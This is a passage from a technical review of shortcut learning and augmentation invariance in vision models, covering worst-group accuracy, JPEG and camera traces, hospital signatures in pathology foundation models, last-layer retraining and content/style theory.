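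Repeating words is an augmentation meant to make a cue useless, and image researchers had been doing the same for years. Before contrastive learning became popular, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained a network to predict the relative position of two patches of a photograph, hoping that this would require it to recognise objects. Lines running from one patch into the next would have revealed their relative position, so they left a gap between the patches and shifted them at random. The network learned to use another cue, chromatic aberration. A camera lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, which leaves faint coloured fringes that vary with distance from the centre of the picture. From these fringes, the network could estimate where in the photograph a patch came from without recognising anything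 in it. Doersch and colleagues removed most of the colour information from the patches to prevent this.

SimCLR's strong colour distortion, which keeps a network from matching crops by their colour histograms, has the same purpose. Xue and colleagues' second result gives a theoretical reason for this practice. When an irrelevant cue identifies every image, enlarging the representation won't preserve the features that matter, so the augmentations have to disturb the cue. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance*, Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues (2026) accept that invariance to some factors can prevent shortcut solutions when data are limited, but they object that hand-designed augmentations discard fine-grained information. Colour distortion, for example, removes information needed for any later task that depends on colour.

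## How do tests on shifted data reveal shortcuts?

Researchers test whether a network recognises cows or only grass by changing the test pictures so that grass no longer goes with the label, then measuring how far accuracy falls.

Accuracy could also fall because the new pictures are harder. A second network, trained on data in which the cue never predicted the label, can rule this out. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, ran this comparison on the bird pictures of Waterbirds. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on birds with random backgrounds misclassified 2.1% of the test pictures, which also had random backgrounds. When 127 of every 128 training pictures had a background that matched the bird, error on the same test pictures rose to 18.2%. The test pictures were evidently not too hard, so the extra errors must come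 from the link between bird and background in the training data. Error was only 8.5% when 15 of every 16 training pictures had matching backgrounds, so a few more mismatched pictures greatly reduced the error.

### Worst-group accuracy

Test sets often have the same imbalance as the training data, and average accuracy then hides the failures. Researchers therefore split the test set into groups. Ye and colleagues define a group as a combination $g=(y,a)$ of a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, such as the background. If $A_g$ is the accuracy in group $g$ and $p_g$ is the group's share of the test pictures, then

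$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g p_g A_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g A_g.$$

Waterbirds has four groups. The table below uses invented numbers for a test set of 2,000 pictures and three imaginary classifiers. One uses only the background, one uses only the bird, and one uses both.

| Group | Pictures | Background only | Bird only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 1,400 | 100% | 95% | 99% |
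| Water bird on water | 500 | 100% | 95% | 96% |
| Land bird on water | 60 | 0% | 95% | 80% |
| Water bird on land | 40 | 0% | 95% | 40% |
| Average accuracy | 2,000 | 95% | 95% | 96.5% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 95% | 40% |

The background classifier and the bird classifier each get 1,900 pictures right, so they have the same average accuracy. The classifier that uses both the background and the bird has the highest average accuracy of the three, so anyone choosing by that measure would pick it, even though it gets most pictures of water birds on land wrong.

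Worst-group accuracy has practical drawbacks. The 40% in the last column is based on only 40 pictures, so its standard error is about 8 percentage points, and small differences between methods mean little unless the rare groups are large. The measure also requires labels for the spurious attribute. Ye and colleagues make the same point about Group DRO, a training method that minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average loss and requires a group label for every training example.

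### Traces of cameras and image files

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image software leave in pixels. People mostly cannot see these traces, so they are less likely to think of labelling them than they are a background. JPEG compression, for instance, shrinks a file by discarding fine detail, and a quality setting controls how much. Such traces can predict what a picture shows because people photograph different subjects with different equipment. In LAION, a large collection of captioned images from the web, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

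Stojnić and colleagues measured separately whether a representation encodes these traces and whether the traces disturb recognition. To test encoding, they trained a linear probe to predict properties such as the JPEG setting. To test disturbance, they used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test image by the most similar images in a stored collection. In one run, the stored images of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test image and all other stored images had a different one. In the other run, they reversed the settings. The difference in accuracy between the two runs measures the disturbance, and would be zero for an encoder that ignored compression. The test for cameras is similar. Given a query photograph, the encoder has to find a photograph of the same subject taken with another type of camera, among distractors taken with either the same type of camera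 as the query or a different type.

In the main experiment, the researchers recompressed the ImageNet training images with 22 JPEG settings (11 quality levels, each with two ways of storing colour). They assigned one setting at random to each of the 1,000 classes. An image received its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise. They trained a separate ResNet-50 for each of seven values of $p$ from 0 to 100%. Even at 100%, about 45 classes shared each setting, so the setting could narrow down the class but not identify it.

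Tying the class to the JPEG setting was enough to create a shortcut. At $p=0$, the probe could barely predict the JPEG setting. As $p$ increased, both the encoding and the disturbance grew. Accuracy on the original test images hardly changed for weak correlations but fell for strong ones, while accuracy on test images recompressed by the training rule rose. Stojnić and colleagues got similar results when they tied the class to image size instead, and when they replaced the ResNet with two vision transformers, which have a different design.

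The networks also became better at predicting resizing, camera make and aperture, although nobody had linked these to the classes. They had apparently become sensitive to fine pixel detail in general.

Stojnić and colleagues also measured the link between class and JPEG setting in unmanipulated data, using Cramér's V, which is 0 for unrelated variables and 1 for a perfect association. It was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive to JPEG traces, but this is weak evidence by itself that the stronger link made them so, since the two datasets differ in many other ways.

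The experiment on LAION is more convincing. About 40 million LAION images still carry records of the camera and its settings. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and chose three subsets of 6.4 million images each. The subsets differed in how strongly topic was linked to camera settings, with a Cramér's V of 0.396, 0.255 (the natural level) and 0.166. They trained an encoder on each subset with the method of CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. The encoder trained on the strongest link showed the most disturbance and the worst recognition, while the one trained on the weakest link showed the best recognition and, in most comparisons, the least disturbance. The probe results showed no clear order, so a trace can become more disruptive without becoming easier to read from the representation.

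Stojnić and colleagues tested two remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on unmodified ImageNet. One added colour jitter, greyscale conversion and blur to the training augmentations. The other added a linear layer after the trained encoder and trained that layer to make the JPEG setting unpredictable from its output while keeping the output close to the original representation.

| | Standard training | Extra augmentations | Extra layer | Both |
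|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, JPEG setting (chance 17%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Probe accuracy, resizing (chance 33%) | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Disturbance by JPEG setting, points | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Disturbance by resizing, points | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Disturbance by camera type, points | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Recognition accuracy | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

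The augmentations roughly halved the disturbance from all three sources and lowered recognition accuracy by about one point. Most of the traces remained readable, so the network had learned to rely on them less without erasing them. The augmentations also raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, from 26.4% to 30.0%. Stojnić and colleagues attribute this gain to weaker shortcuts, but training on greyscale images might help with black-and-white drawings anyway.

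The extra layer was trained only on JPEG labels, yet it also reduced disturbance from resizing and camera type. As Stojnić and colleagues point out, this contradicts *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), which found that mitigating one shortcut amplified others. The results may differ because the earlier work dealt with visible cues such as watermarks, and a network that loses one visible cue can use another that it detects in a different way. JPEG compression, resizing and lenses all alter the same fine detail, so a network that stops using that detail stops relying on all three cues. If this explanation is right, removing a shortcut also reduces reliance on related cues, but it may leave reliance on unrelated cues unchanged or even increase it.

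Whether an encoder should ignore fine pixel traces also depends on what it is for. These traces are useful evidence for telling AI-generated images from photographs, and networks trained with strong links between JPEG setting and class did this better than the ordinary network. Invariance to the traces would be invalid for that task.

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Medical images can carry traces of the hospital that produced them, just as photographs can carry traces of the camera. Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, which laboratories cut, stain and scan in slightly different ways. Several companies and universities have trained large encoders, called pathology foundation models, on millions of images of these slices so that others can build diagnostic tools on them. If one hospital contributes mostly tumours and another mostly healthy tissue,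 a tool can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the cancer.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced a robustness index for this problem. For each image patch $i$ they look up its $k$ nearest neighbours in the representation, with $k=50$, and compute

$$R_k = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(y_{ij}=y_i)}{\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(c_{ij}=c_i)}.$$

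Here $y_i$ is the cancer type of patch $i$ and $c_i$ is its hospital, $y_{ij}$ and $c_{ij}$ are the cancer type and hospital of its $j$-th neighbour, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The index is above 1 if neighbours share the patch's cancer type more often than its hospital.

Of ten models tested on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five centres, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a logistic regression on its representation identified the hospital with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%.

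De Jong and colleagues also traced a nearest-neighbour classifier's mistakes to the neighbours that caused them. If hospitals had no influence, about a fifth of these misleading neighbours would come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended the tests to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 centres, and found deficits in every model. Their benchmark, PathoROB, uses a revised index. In the original formula, a neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the hospital counts in the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the ratio towards 1. The revised index leaves such neighbours out. It is

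$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{\mathrm{SO}}{\mathrm{SO}+\mathrm{OS}},$$

where SO is the number of neighbours with the same biological class but another hospital, and OS the number with another class but the same hospital. It runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.5 when the two influences balance, so its values are not comparable with de Jong and colleagues' ratios. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, give the range for the 20 models as 0.463 to 0.877.

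BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several members of the team work, describes a case where a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue. BIFOLD also reports that larger models with more diverse training data did better. But size alone seems to have limited value. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve pathology models under eleven realistic image changes. It found that all were more robust than ordinary convolutional networks, but that mid-sized models matched or beat the largest.

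Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (July 2026) showed in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that a single index can hide how few patches it uses. On Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node images from breast cancer patients, most patches had no SO or OS neighbours within the range that the revised index examines. Between 10% and 46% of patches contributed to the score, depending on the model, so the index scored different models on different sets of patches.

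Grisi and colleagues instead search outwards from every patch until they find five neighbours of each kind. The margin of patch $i$ is

$$m_i = \frac{d_i^{\mathrm{OS}} - d_i^{\mathrm{SO}}}{d_i^{\mathrm{OS}} + d_i^{\mathrm{SO}}},$$

where $d_i^{\mathrm{SO}}$ and $d_i^{\mathrm{OS}}$ are the average distances to the five nearest neighbours of each kind. A positive margin means that matching tissue from another hospital is closer than different tissue from the same hospital. At a margin of 0.2, the different tissue is 1.5 times as far away.

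Across 20 models, the median margin on Camelyon ranged from −0.44 to 0.20, and the share of patches with a margin of zero or below ranged from 9.2% to 99.3%. Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median, but this share was 12.9% for Virchow2 and 22.5% for CONCH. A tool built on CONCH would therefore have more patches at risk than its median alone would indicate.

To see whether the margins predict shortcut learning, Grisi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on data in which the link between hospital and tissue class ranged from none to complete. They tested the classifiers on balanced data from the same hospitals. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.93 on three datasets. For hospitals absent from training, the correlations were weaker, between 0.64 and 0.85. The older index predicted the losses about as well, but the new measure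 also shows which patches are vulnerable.

In another July 2026 paper, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues reported that further training can remove much of the signature. It raised the PathoROB index of all ten models they tried, from 0.72 to 0.87 on average and from 0.47 to 0.81 for Phikon-v2. Before fine-tuning, automatic clusters of Phikon-v2's Camelyon representations partly matched the hospitals and were unrelated to the presence of a tumour. Afterwards, they matched the presence of a tumour fairly well and no longer matched the hospitals. None of these hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning.

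Filiot and colleagues also report a 43% improvement in performance, but this figure is the average drop in a model's summed rank across three benchmarks. The scores themselves rose modestly. On a benchmark of diagnostic and prognostic tasks, for example, the average rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100. The researchers work for Waiv, which developed the method, and the main text of their paper does not describe the recipe. But they have released two of the fine-tuned models, so others can check the results.

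Some evidence suggests that a strong signature need not do much harm. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (February 2026) tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes in stain and scanner. Several held up encouragingly, especially after a few slides with varied staining were added to the training set. Ebbert and Della Corte tested how well seven encoders graded prostate cancer on slides they had not trained on. HistoEncoder was the most accurate, at 59.7%, although individual slides were also easiest to identify from its representation, with 90.3% accuracy. Virchow2 had a weaker slide signature but graded with only 47.2% accuracy. With nine slides from one hospital, these differences could be chance, but they suggest that an encoder shouldn't be judged only by how much irrelevant information a probe can find in it.

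### Is the core feature missing or underused?

Hibou-L, the model for which 99.3% of Camelyon patches had a margin of zero or below, could still tell tumours from normal tissue with 97% accuracy when the test data included examples of both from each hospital. The model had therefore captured information about tumours, but the hospital's signature overrode it when the two conflicted.

When a network fails on shifted data, the fix depends on whether its encoder has kept the core feature. If it hasn't, someone has to train a better encoder. If it has, but the last layer gives the feature too little weight, training a new last layer is enough and takes very little compute.

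Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson turned this into a practical method in their 2022 paper *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They freeze the encoder of a network that has learned a shortcut and replace its last layer with a new one, fitted on a small dataset in which the cue does not predict the label. For Waterbirds, this would be a set with equal numbers of pictures from all four groups. If worst-group accuracy recovers, the encoder must already have contained the core feature. Their conclusion that retraining the last layer is enough surprised many because it meant the fault lay in the simplest part of the network.

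Tsoy and Konstantinov examined the question layer by layer. Write $e(A,B)$ for the error, on test data without the spurious link, of a network whose earlier layers learn from data $A$ and whose later layers learn from data $B$. Each can be clean or biased. They define two quantities for the earlier layers:

$$\text{encoding} = e(\text{biased},\text{biased}) - e(\text{clean},\text{biased})$$

$$\text{forgetting} = e(\text{biased},\text{clean}) - e(\text{clean},\text{clean})$$

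Encoding is high if the biased earlier layers lead later layers to use the shortcut. Forgetting is high if those earlier layers have lost so much of the core feature that later layers cannot recover it even when trained on clean data.

Layers adapt to one another during training, so training the two parts one after the other would distort the comparison. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore train both networks at once. To get $e(\text{clean},\text{biased})$, for instance, they train one network on clean pictures. At every step, a copy takes the first network's earlier layers and updates only its own later layers on the biased versions of the same pictures. They divide four types of network into six blocks each and move the boundary between earlier and later layers one block at a time, which shows where each quantity builds up.

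The first of the three tasks was Waterbirds. The second was to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, each with a handwritten digit in the corner that indicated the photograph's class. The third was to recognise blond hair in CelebA portraits when hair colour was correlated with gender in the training data.

Forgetting occurred mostly in the last layer, which accounted for 67% to 88% of it when the training data were strongly biased. Giving a biased encoder a last layer trained on clean data removed that share of the extra error. For the ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the share was 67%, so error would fall from 18.2% to about 7.4%, compared with 2.1% for a network trained entirely on clean data. Most of the extra error therefore comes from the last layer underusing the core feature, but part of that feature has also become harder to recover from the encoder's output.

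Encoding built up much earlier. On Waterbirds, a clean encoder made almost no additional errors when its last layer was trained on pictures in which the background nearly always matched the bird. The shortcut therefore enters through the encoder, although a new last layer can undo most of its effect. Where it enters depends on the cue. In DeiT, a small vision transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for about 80% of the encoding of the corner digit. For gender in CelebA, the fifth block accounted for about 60% in every type of network. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that no single layer is the right place to intervene, and that methods that adjust or freeze certain layers have to suit the dataset and the network.

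Stojnić and colleagues' results on camera traces are consistent with this. In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, the JPEG setting became easier to predict up to the third of five blocks, then harder as the deeper layers discarded the trace. When the setting was strongly linked to the class, it became steadily easier to predict through the last block.

These findings support last-layer retraining only under certain conditions. Tsoy and Konstantinov's main results concern networks pretrained on ImageNet, which could probably recognise birds before they saw any biased data. A network trained only on biased data may never learn the core feature, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments on simplicity bias, and retraining the last layer cannot supply a feature the encoder never learned. Tsoy and Konstantinov also gave the last layer a full set of clean training data from the beginning, whereas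 in practice people usually have a finished encoder and a few balanced examples.

In pathology, too, Kömen and colleagues found that corrections applied after training considerably reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate it. Filiot and colleagues conclude that correcting only an encoder's output cannot entirely remove the scanner's influence. Changing the scanner seemed to shift all representations of a slide in roughly the same direction, which suggests that subtracting the shift would be enough. However, fine-tuning one encoder, H-Optimus-0, made it better at matching images of the same tissue from different scanners throughout its depth, and it reached a given level of accuracy about eight blocks earlier than before.

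### What these tests can miss

All the measures above need someone to name the cue. Worst-group accuracy requires background labels, and both robustness indices and the margins require hospital labels. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a confounder nobody has specified. Even a named cue can be vague. "Hospital" covers the scanner, the stain, the surgeon's technique and more, and a low score doesn't show which of them is responsible. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) criticise current evaluations for rarely tracing a change in performance to a specific, measurable property of the stain. Their protocol instead simulates known amounts of staining variation.

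Another kind of test hides the part of the image where the core feature should be. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) covered the lungs in chest X-rays and trained a network to detect five conditions from what remained. They measured the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. With a rectangle over the lungs, the AUC for pneumonia was still at least 0.74, whereas a simple model given only the patient's sex, year of birth and the angle of the X-ray reached 0.60. For all five conditions, networks trained on whole images also did better on images without the lungs than on images of the lungs alone.

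This strongly suggests a shortcut but does not identify it. It does not prove one for every condition, because some signs of disease lie outside the masked area, such as an enlarged heart between the lungs or fluid around them.

Sourget and colleagues' second dataset shows how a network can pass one test and fail another. They trained networks to detect glaucoma from photographs of the retina, where doctors look at the optic disc. With the disc covered, the AUC was between 0.44 and 0.58, close to chance, as one would expect if the networks relied on the disc. But the networks were also sensitive to the disc's size, which alone does not indicate glaucoma. When the researchers changed the size of the visible area in only one of the two classes, a network trained on discs alone separated the classes perfectly.

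A further problem with hospital tests is that differences between hospitals can include real biology. PathoROB samples its datasets so that the hospital gives no information about the biological class, which makes the hospital a nuisance by Achille and Soatto's definition. In practice, a specialist centre may treat more advanced cancers, and patient populations differ. Ebbert and Della Corte list immune infiltration and the character of the surrounding tissue, as well as laboratory processing, among the things that make a patient's slides recognisable. An encoder that removed every difference between hospitals could also lose some of this biological information.

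Processing the same tissue repeatedly can help separate technical differences from biological ones. Filiot and colleagues used one collection with 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines, and another with neighbouring slices of the same tissue in 91 combinations of stain and scanner. Differences between scans of the same sample must be technical, so invariance to them discards no biology in itself. However, these collections do not show how to handle differences between patients. Filiot and colleagues accept that enforcing invariance could plausibly erase useful biological signal. They saw little sign of this in their benchmark scores, but a benchmark can only reveal the loss of information that its tasks require.

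## What information does training for invariance remove?

Benchmarks measure lost information one task at a time, but a theoretical analysis can cover every task if it starts with a model of how images are generated and what an augmentation changes in them.

### Content and style

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) provides such a model. Each image $x$ comes from a list of hidden numbers $z$, the latent factors, which might be an object's size, position and hue. A fixed function $f$ renders the factors as an image. The factors split into content $c$ and style $s$, and an augmented copy $\tilde{x}$ has the same content as the original but may have a different style:

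$$x = f(c, s), \qquad \tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s}).$$

In each copy, only a randomly chosen set $A$ of style factors gets new values. A flip, for instance, moves an object without changing its colour.

The proofs require three further assumptions. The function $f$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so the image determines every factor. The factors have a smooth probability density $p(z)$ that is positive almost everywhere, so essentially no combination of factors is impossible. Finally, every style factor belongs to some set $A$ that has a positive probability of being drawn, and the new values $\tilde{s}_A$ can be anywhere in a small region around the old ones. Content and style may otherwise depend on each other, and content may even cause style.

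Suppose the content consists of $n_c$ numbers and a smooth encoder $g$ outputs $n_c$ numbers between 0 and 1. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that if $g$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde{x})\|^2 - H(g(x)),$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how evenly the outputs spread out, then $g(x)=h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. The output contains everything about the content and depends on nothing else.

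The proof first shows that the output can depend only on content. When the loss is at its minimum, an image and its augmented copy must have the same output. If the output depended on a style factor anywhere, changing that factor would produce different outputs for some share of the pairs. The proof then shows that $h$ must be invertible, because maximum entropy requires the outputs to fill the $n_c$-dimensional cube evenly, and a smooth encoder that merged different content values could not do that. Two companion theorems prove the same result for encoders that are invertible by design and for generative models fitted to pairs of views.

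With infinitely many negatives, InfoNCE has the same two parts, so the theorem describes contrastive learning in that limit. The theorem is consistent with Robinson and colleagues' proof that an encoder can reach the lowest contrastive loss while suppressing a feature, because the two results assume different output sizes. In their setting, a single feature is enough to fill the whole output sphere, whereas in the theorem the output has exactly as many dimensions as the content. When von Kügelgen and colleagues made the output smaller than the content in simulations, the encoder learned only a lower-dimensional mixture of the content.

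In the theorem, "content" means only whatever the augmentation always leaves fixed, which may not include everything a later task needs. Under colour distortion, colour is style by definition, so the theorem guarantees that the ideal encoder drops it, even if the later task is to sort cars by colour. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that the choice of augmentation implicitly defines content and style, and they urge particular care in medical imaging.

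A style factor can remain predictable after the encoder drops it, because the content may predict it. Simulations with five content and five style factors measured how well each group could be predicted from the encoder's output. The $R^2$ for content was at least 0.98 throughout. For style it was 0.07 when all the factors were independent and every style factor changed, and 0.80 when style depended on content. Style was also partly predictable when the content factors were correlated, because they needed fewer dimensions and the encoder used the rest for style. The $R^2$ for style was then 0.37, even though content did not influence style.

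### What real augmentations removed

An augmentation acts on pixels, so nobody can be sure in advance which latent factors it will change. To find out, von Kügelgen and colleagues built Causal3DIdent, a dataset of rendered scenes with known factors. Each scene shows one of seven objects, such as a teapot, hare or cow, above a coloured ground and under a coloured spotlight. The object's position, rotation and hue depend partly on its class. Its position also depends on the spotlight's position, and the hue of some objects depends on the surrounding colours. Hares, for example, tend to blend into the background.

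They trained a ResNet-18 with InfoNCE and an output of eight numbers, then predicted each factor from the output. The table gives accuracy for the object's class, where guessing scores 0.14, and $R^2$ for the other factors. Large crops keep 80% to 100% of the image, and small crops keep 8% to 100%. For the last row, they rendered the scene again with different hues instead of distorting pixels.

| Views differ by | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
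|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Image rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| New hues, rendered | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

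The theory predicts some of the losses. Colour distortion during training removed information about hue from the representation, and cropping removed information about position. Rotation removed information about both the object's orientation and its position, because rotating an image moves everything away from its centre.

Training for invariance can remove factors that the augmentation does not change. Cropping an image does not change the object's class, so class should count as content, and the theory does not predict its loss. Yet with small crops alone, the encoder retained only the background hue, and class accuracy fell to chance. This is feature suppression, as in SimCLR without colour distortion. Class accuracy was also low, at 0.42, with colour distortion alone, but it was 1.00 when the objects were rendered in new hues instead. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that distortion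 produces colour combinations that the renderer never would, and that the encoder can use whatever stays constant in those combinations as a shortcut.

Object hue still scores 0.30 in the last two rows, while background hue scores almost zero. The dataset ties object hue to class but draws background hue independently, so the encoder has probably kept the class, and a predictor can guess the typical object hue from that.

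### How much information two views share

Information theory describes the same loss without assuming a renderer. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, call an encoder sufficient if its output keeps everything one view reveals about the other, and minimal sufficient if it keeps as little else as possible. If training produces minimal sufficient encoders, the information shared by the two views $v_1$ and $v_2$ determines what the representation contains. For a task with answer $y$, they prove that the best views solve

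$$\min_{v_1,v_2} I(v_1;v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1;y)=I(v_2;y)=I(x;y).$$

The views should share all the information needed for the later task and as little else as possible. If they share too little, some of that information is lost, and if they share too much, the representation can keep irrelevant detail that makes the task harder to learn. Tian and colleagues found this pattern using pairs of patches from the same photograph as views. As they moved the patches further apart, accuracy on two sets of object photographs rose and then fell, peaking at an offset of 128 pixels. They also used the principle to justify stronger augmentation, which raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet to 73.0%, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR.

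The constraint in the formula includes $y$, so applying the advice exactly requires knowing the task. A small example shows what happens when the task changes. Suppose an image shows one of four equally common shapes in one of four equally common colours. Let $v_1$ be the original image and $v_2$ a copy with a new colour, chosen uniformly at random. The views share only the shape, which carries $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information because the four shapes are equally likely. A minimal sufficient encoder keeps only the shape.

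If colour is independent of shape, knowing the shape doesn't help anyone guess the original colour, and the best possible accuracy is 25%. Now suppose each shape has its own usual colour, which it has 70% of the time, with the other three colours at 10% each. Once the shape is known, the remaining uncertainty about colour is

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 3\times 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 1.36 \text{ bits}.$$

Knowing the shape reduces the uncertainty about colour by 0.64 bits, from 2 bits to 1.36. Guessing each shape's usual colour is right 70% of the time.

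| | Colour independent of shape | Colour matches shape 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the original image | 4 bits | 3.36 bits |
| Information shared by the two views | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Information about colour that survives | 0 bits | 0.64 bits |
| Information about colour that is lost | 2 bits | 1.36 bits |
| Best accuracy on colour | 25% | 70% |

A probe that reached 70% would be using shape as a shortcut for colour, so its accuracy would not show that the encoder had kept much of the colour. The probe would get every unusually coloured image wrong, and its accuracy would fall to 25% on data where shape and colour were independent.

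The example also shows that the amount of information two views share is not enough to judge the pair. The shape and colour tasks each require 2 bits, and the views share exactly 2 bits. Yet the views are ideal for the shape task and, when shape and colour are independent, useless for the colour task.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, turn this problem into a theorem. Let $T$ be what a later task needs to know and $z_{\min}$ the minimal sufficient representation of $v_1$. Then

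$$I(v_1;T) = I(z_{\min};T) + I(v_1;T\mid v_2).$$

The last term is the information $v_1$ adds about the answer once $v_2$ is known, and the minimal representation loses all of it. The equation becomes $2 = 0 + 2$ in the example with independent colours, and $2 = 0.64 + 1.36$ with the 70% match. Other sufficient representations may keep part of the last term. Wang and colleagues give the example of a video whose picture and sound are the two views. The information they share may be enough to identify a person, but not to follow an object across the screen.

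Wang and colleagues also relate missing information to error. For classification, if $m$ bits about the answer are missing, the lowest achievable error is at most $1-2^{-m}$. For independent colours, this bound is 75%, which is also the true lowest error. For the 70% match, the bound is 61% but the true lowest error is 30%. A higher upper bound doesn't prove a higher error, though they expect minimal representations to do worse because the bound for those representations is higher. For numerical predictions, they give an equation rather than a bound. If the prediction errors follow one of three standard distributions, every missing bit multiplies the smallest achievable squared error by four.

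Whether the theorem matters in practice depends on how close trained encoders are to minimal. Wang and colleagues added penalties to SimCLR that were meant to remove unshared information. Accuracy changed little, so they concluded that the representation was already nearly minimal. This is weak evidence, because the penalties measure the distance between the two views' vectors, which the contrastive loss already reduces. Their results for longer training are more informative, because when they trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 for 600 epochs instead of 100, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose but average accuracy on other datasets fell, as one would expect if training gradually removed information that only the other datasets needed.

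### Directions that augmentation marks as irrelevant

In linear models, the lost information has a simple geometric form. Fleissner, Ghoshdastidar and Kpotufe (2026), in *An Analysis of Self-Supervised Pre-Training with Dependent Samples*, start with a vector of features $g(x)$ and record how each augmentation $\phi_l$ moves it:

$$u_l(x) = g(\phi_l(x)) - g(x).$$

They treat every direction that these differences span as irrelevant. To estimate which directions to keep, they average over images and over the $L$ augmentations,

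$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}\,[u_l(x)\,u_l(x)^{\top}],$$

and keep the $k$ directions along which $\Sigma$ is smallest, where the designer chooses $k$. The representation is the projection of $g(x)$ onto those directions.

Suppose a weighted sum $w\cdot g(x)$ solves a later task. If no augmentation changes the sum, then $w\cdot u_l(x)=0$ for every difference, and the projection doesn't affect the task as long as $k$ is large enough to include all the directions that augmentation doesn't change. If $w$ lies along one of the discarded directions, the projection removes all the information used to solve the task.

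Most cases fall between these extremes. Suppose $g(x)$ consists of two uncorrelated features with equal variance, shape and colour, and an augmentation moves them together along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. With $k=1$, the representation keeps only the perpendicular direction, $0.8\times\text{shape} - 0.6\times\text{colour}$. The best linear predictions from this representation have an $R^2$ of $0.8^2=0.64$ for shape and 0.36 for colour. An augmentation intended mainly to remove colour therefore also removes about a third of the information about shape and leaves some of the colour. Image rotation in Causal3DIdent similarly affected both rotation and position.

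The linear account makes the strong assumption that if a single step along a direction is harmless, the direction is irrelevant at any distance. Making a photograph slightly brighter doesn't change what it shows, but an encoder that discards brightness may have trouble telling day from night. Individually harmless changes can also add up. Hiding one pixel rarely matters, but if the augmentations hide every pixel in turn, the differences span the whole input space. Fleissner and colleagues prove that using more augmentations of each image can make the estimate of the subspace more accurate, but warn that too many may leave a subspace without the features that predict the answer.

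### Why practice is milder than theory

The theorems apply to encoders that are exactly invariant, but trained encoders are only approximately so. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, for example, training with random rotation removed only part of the orientation information.

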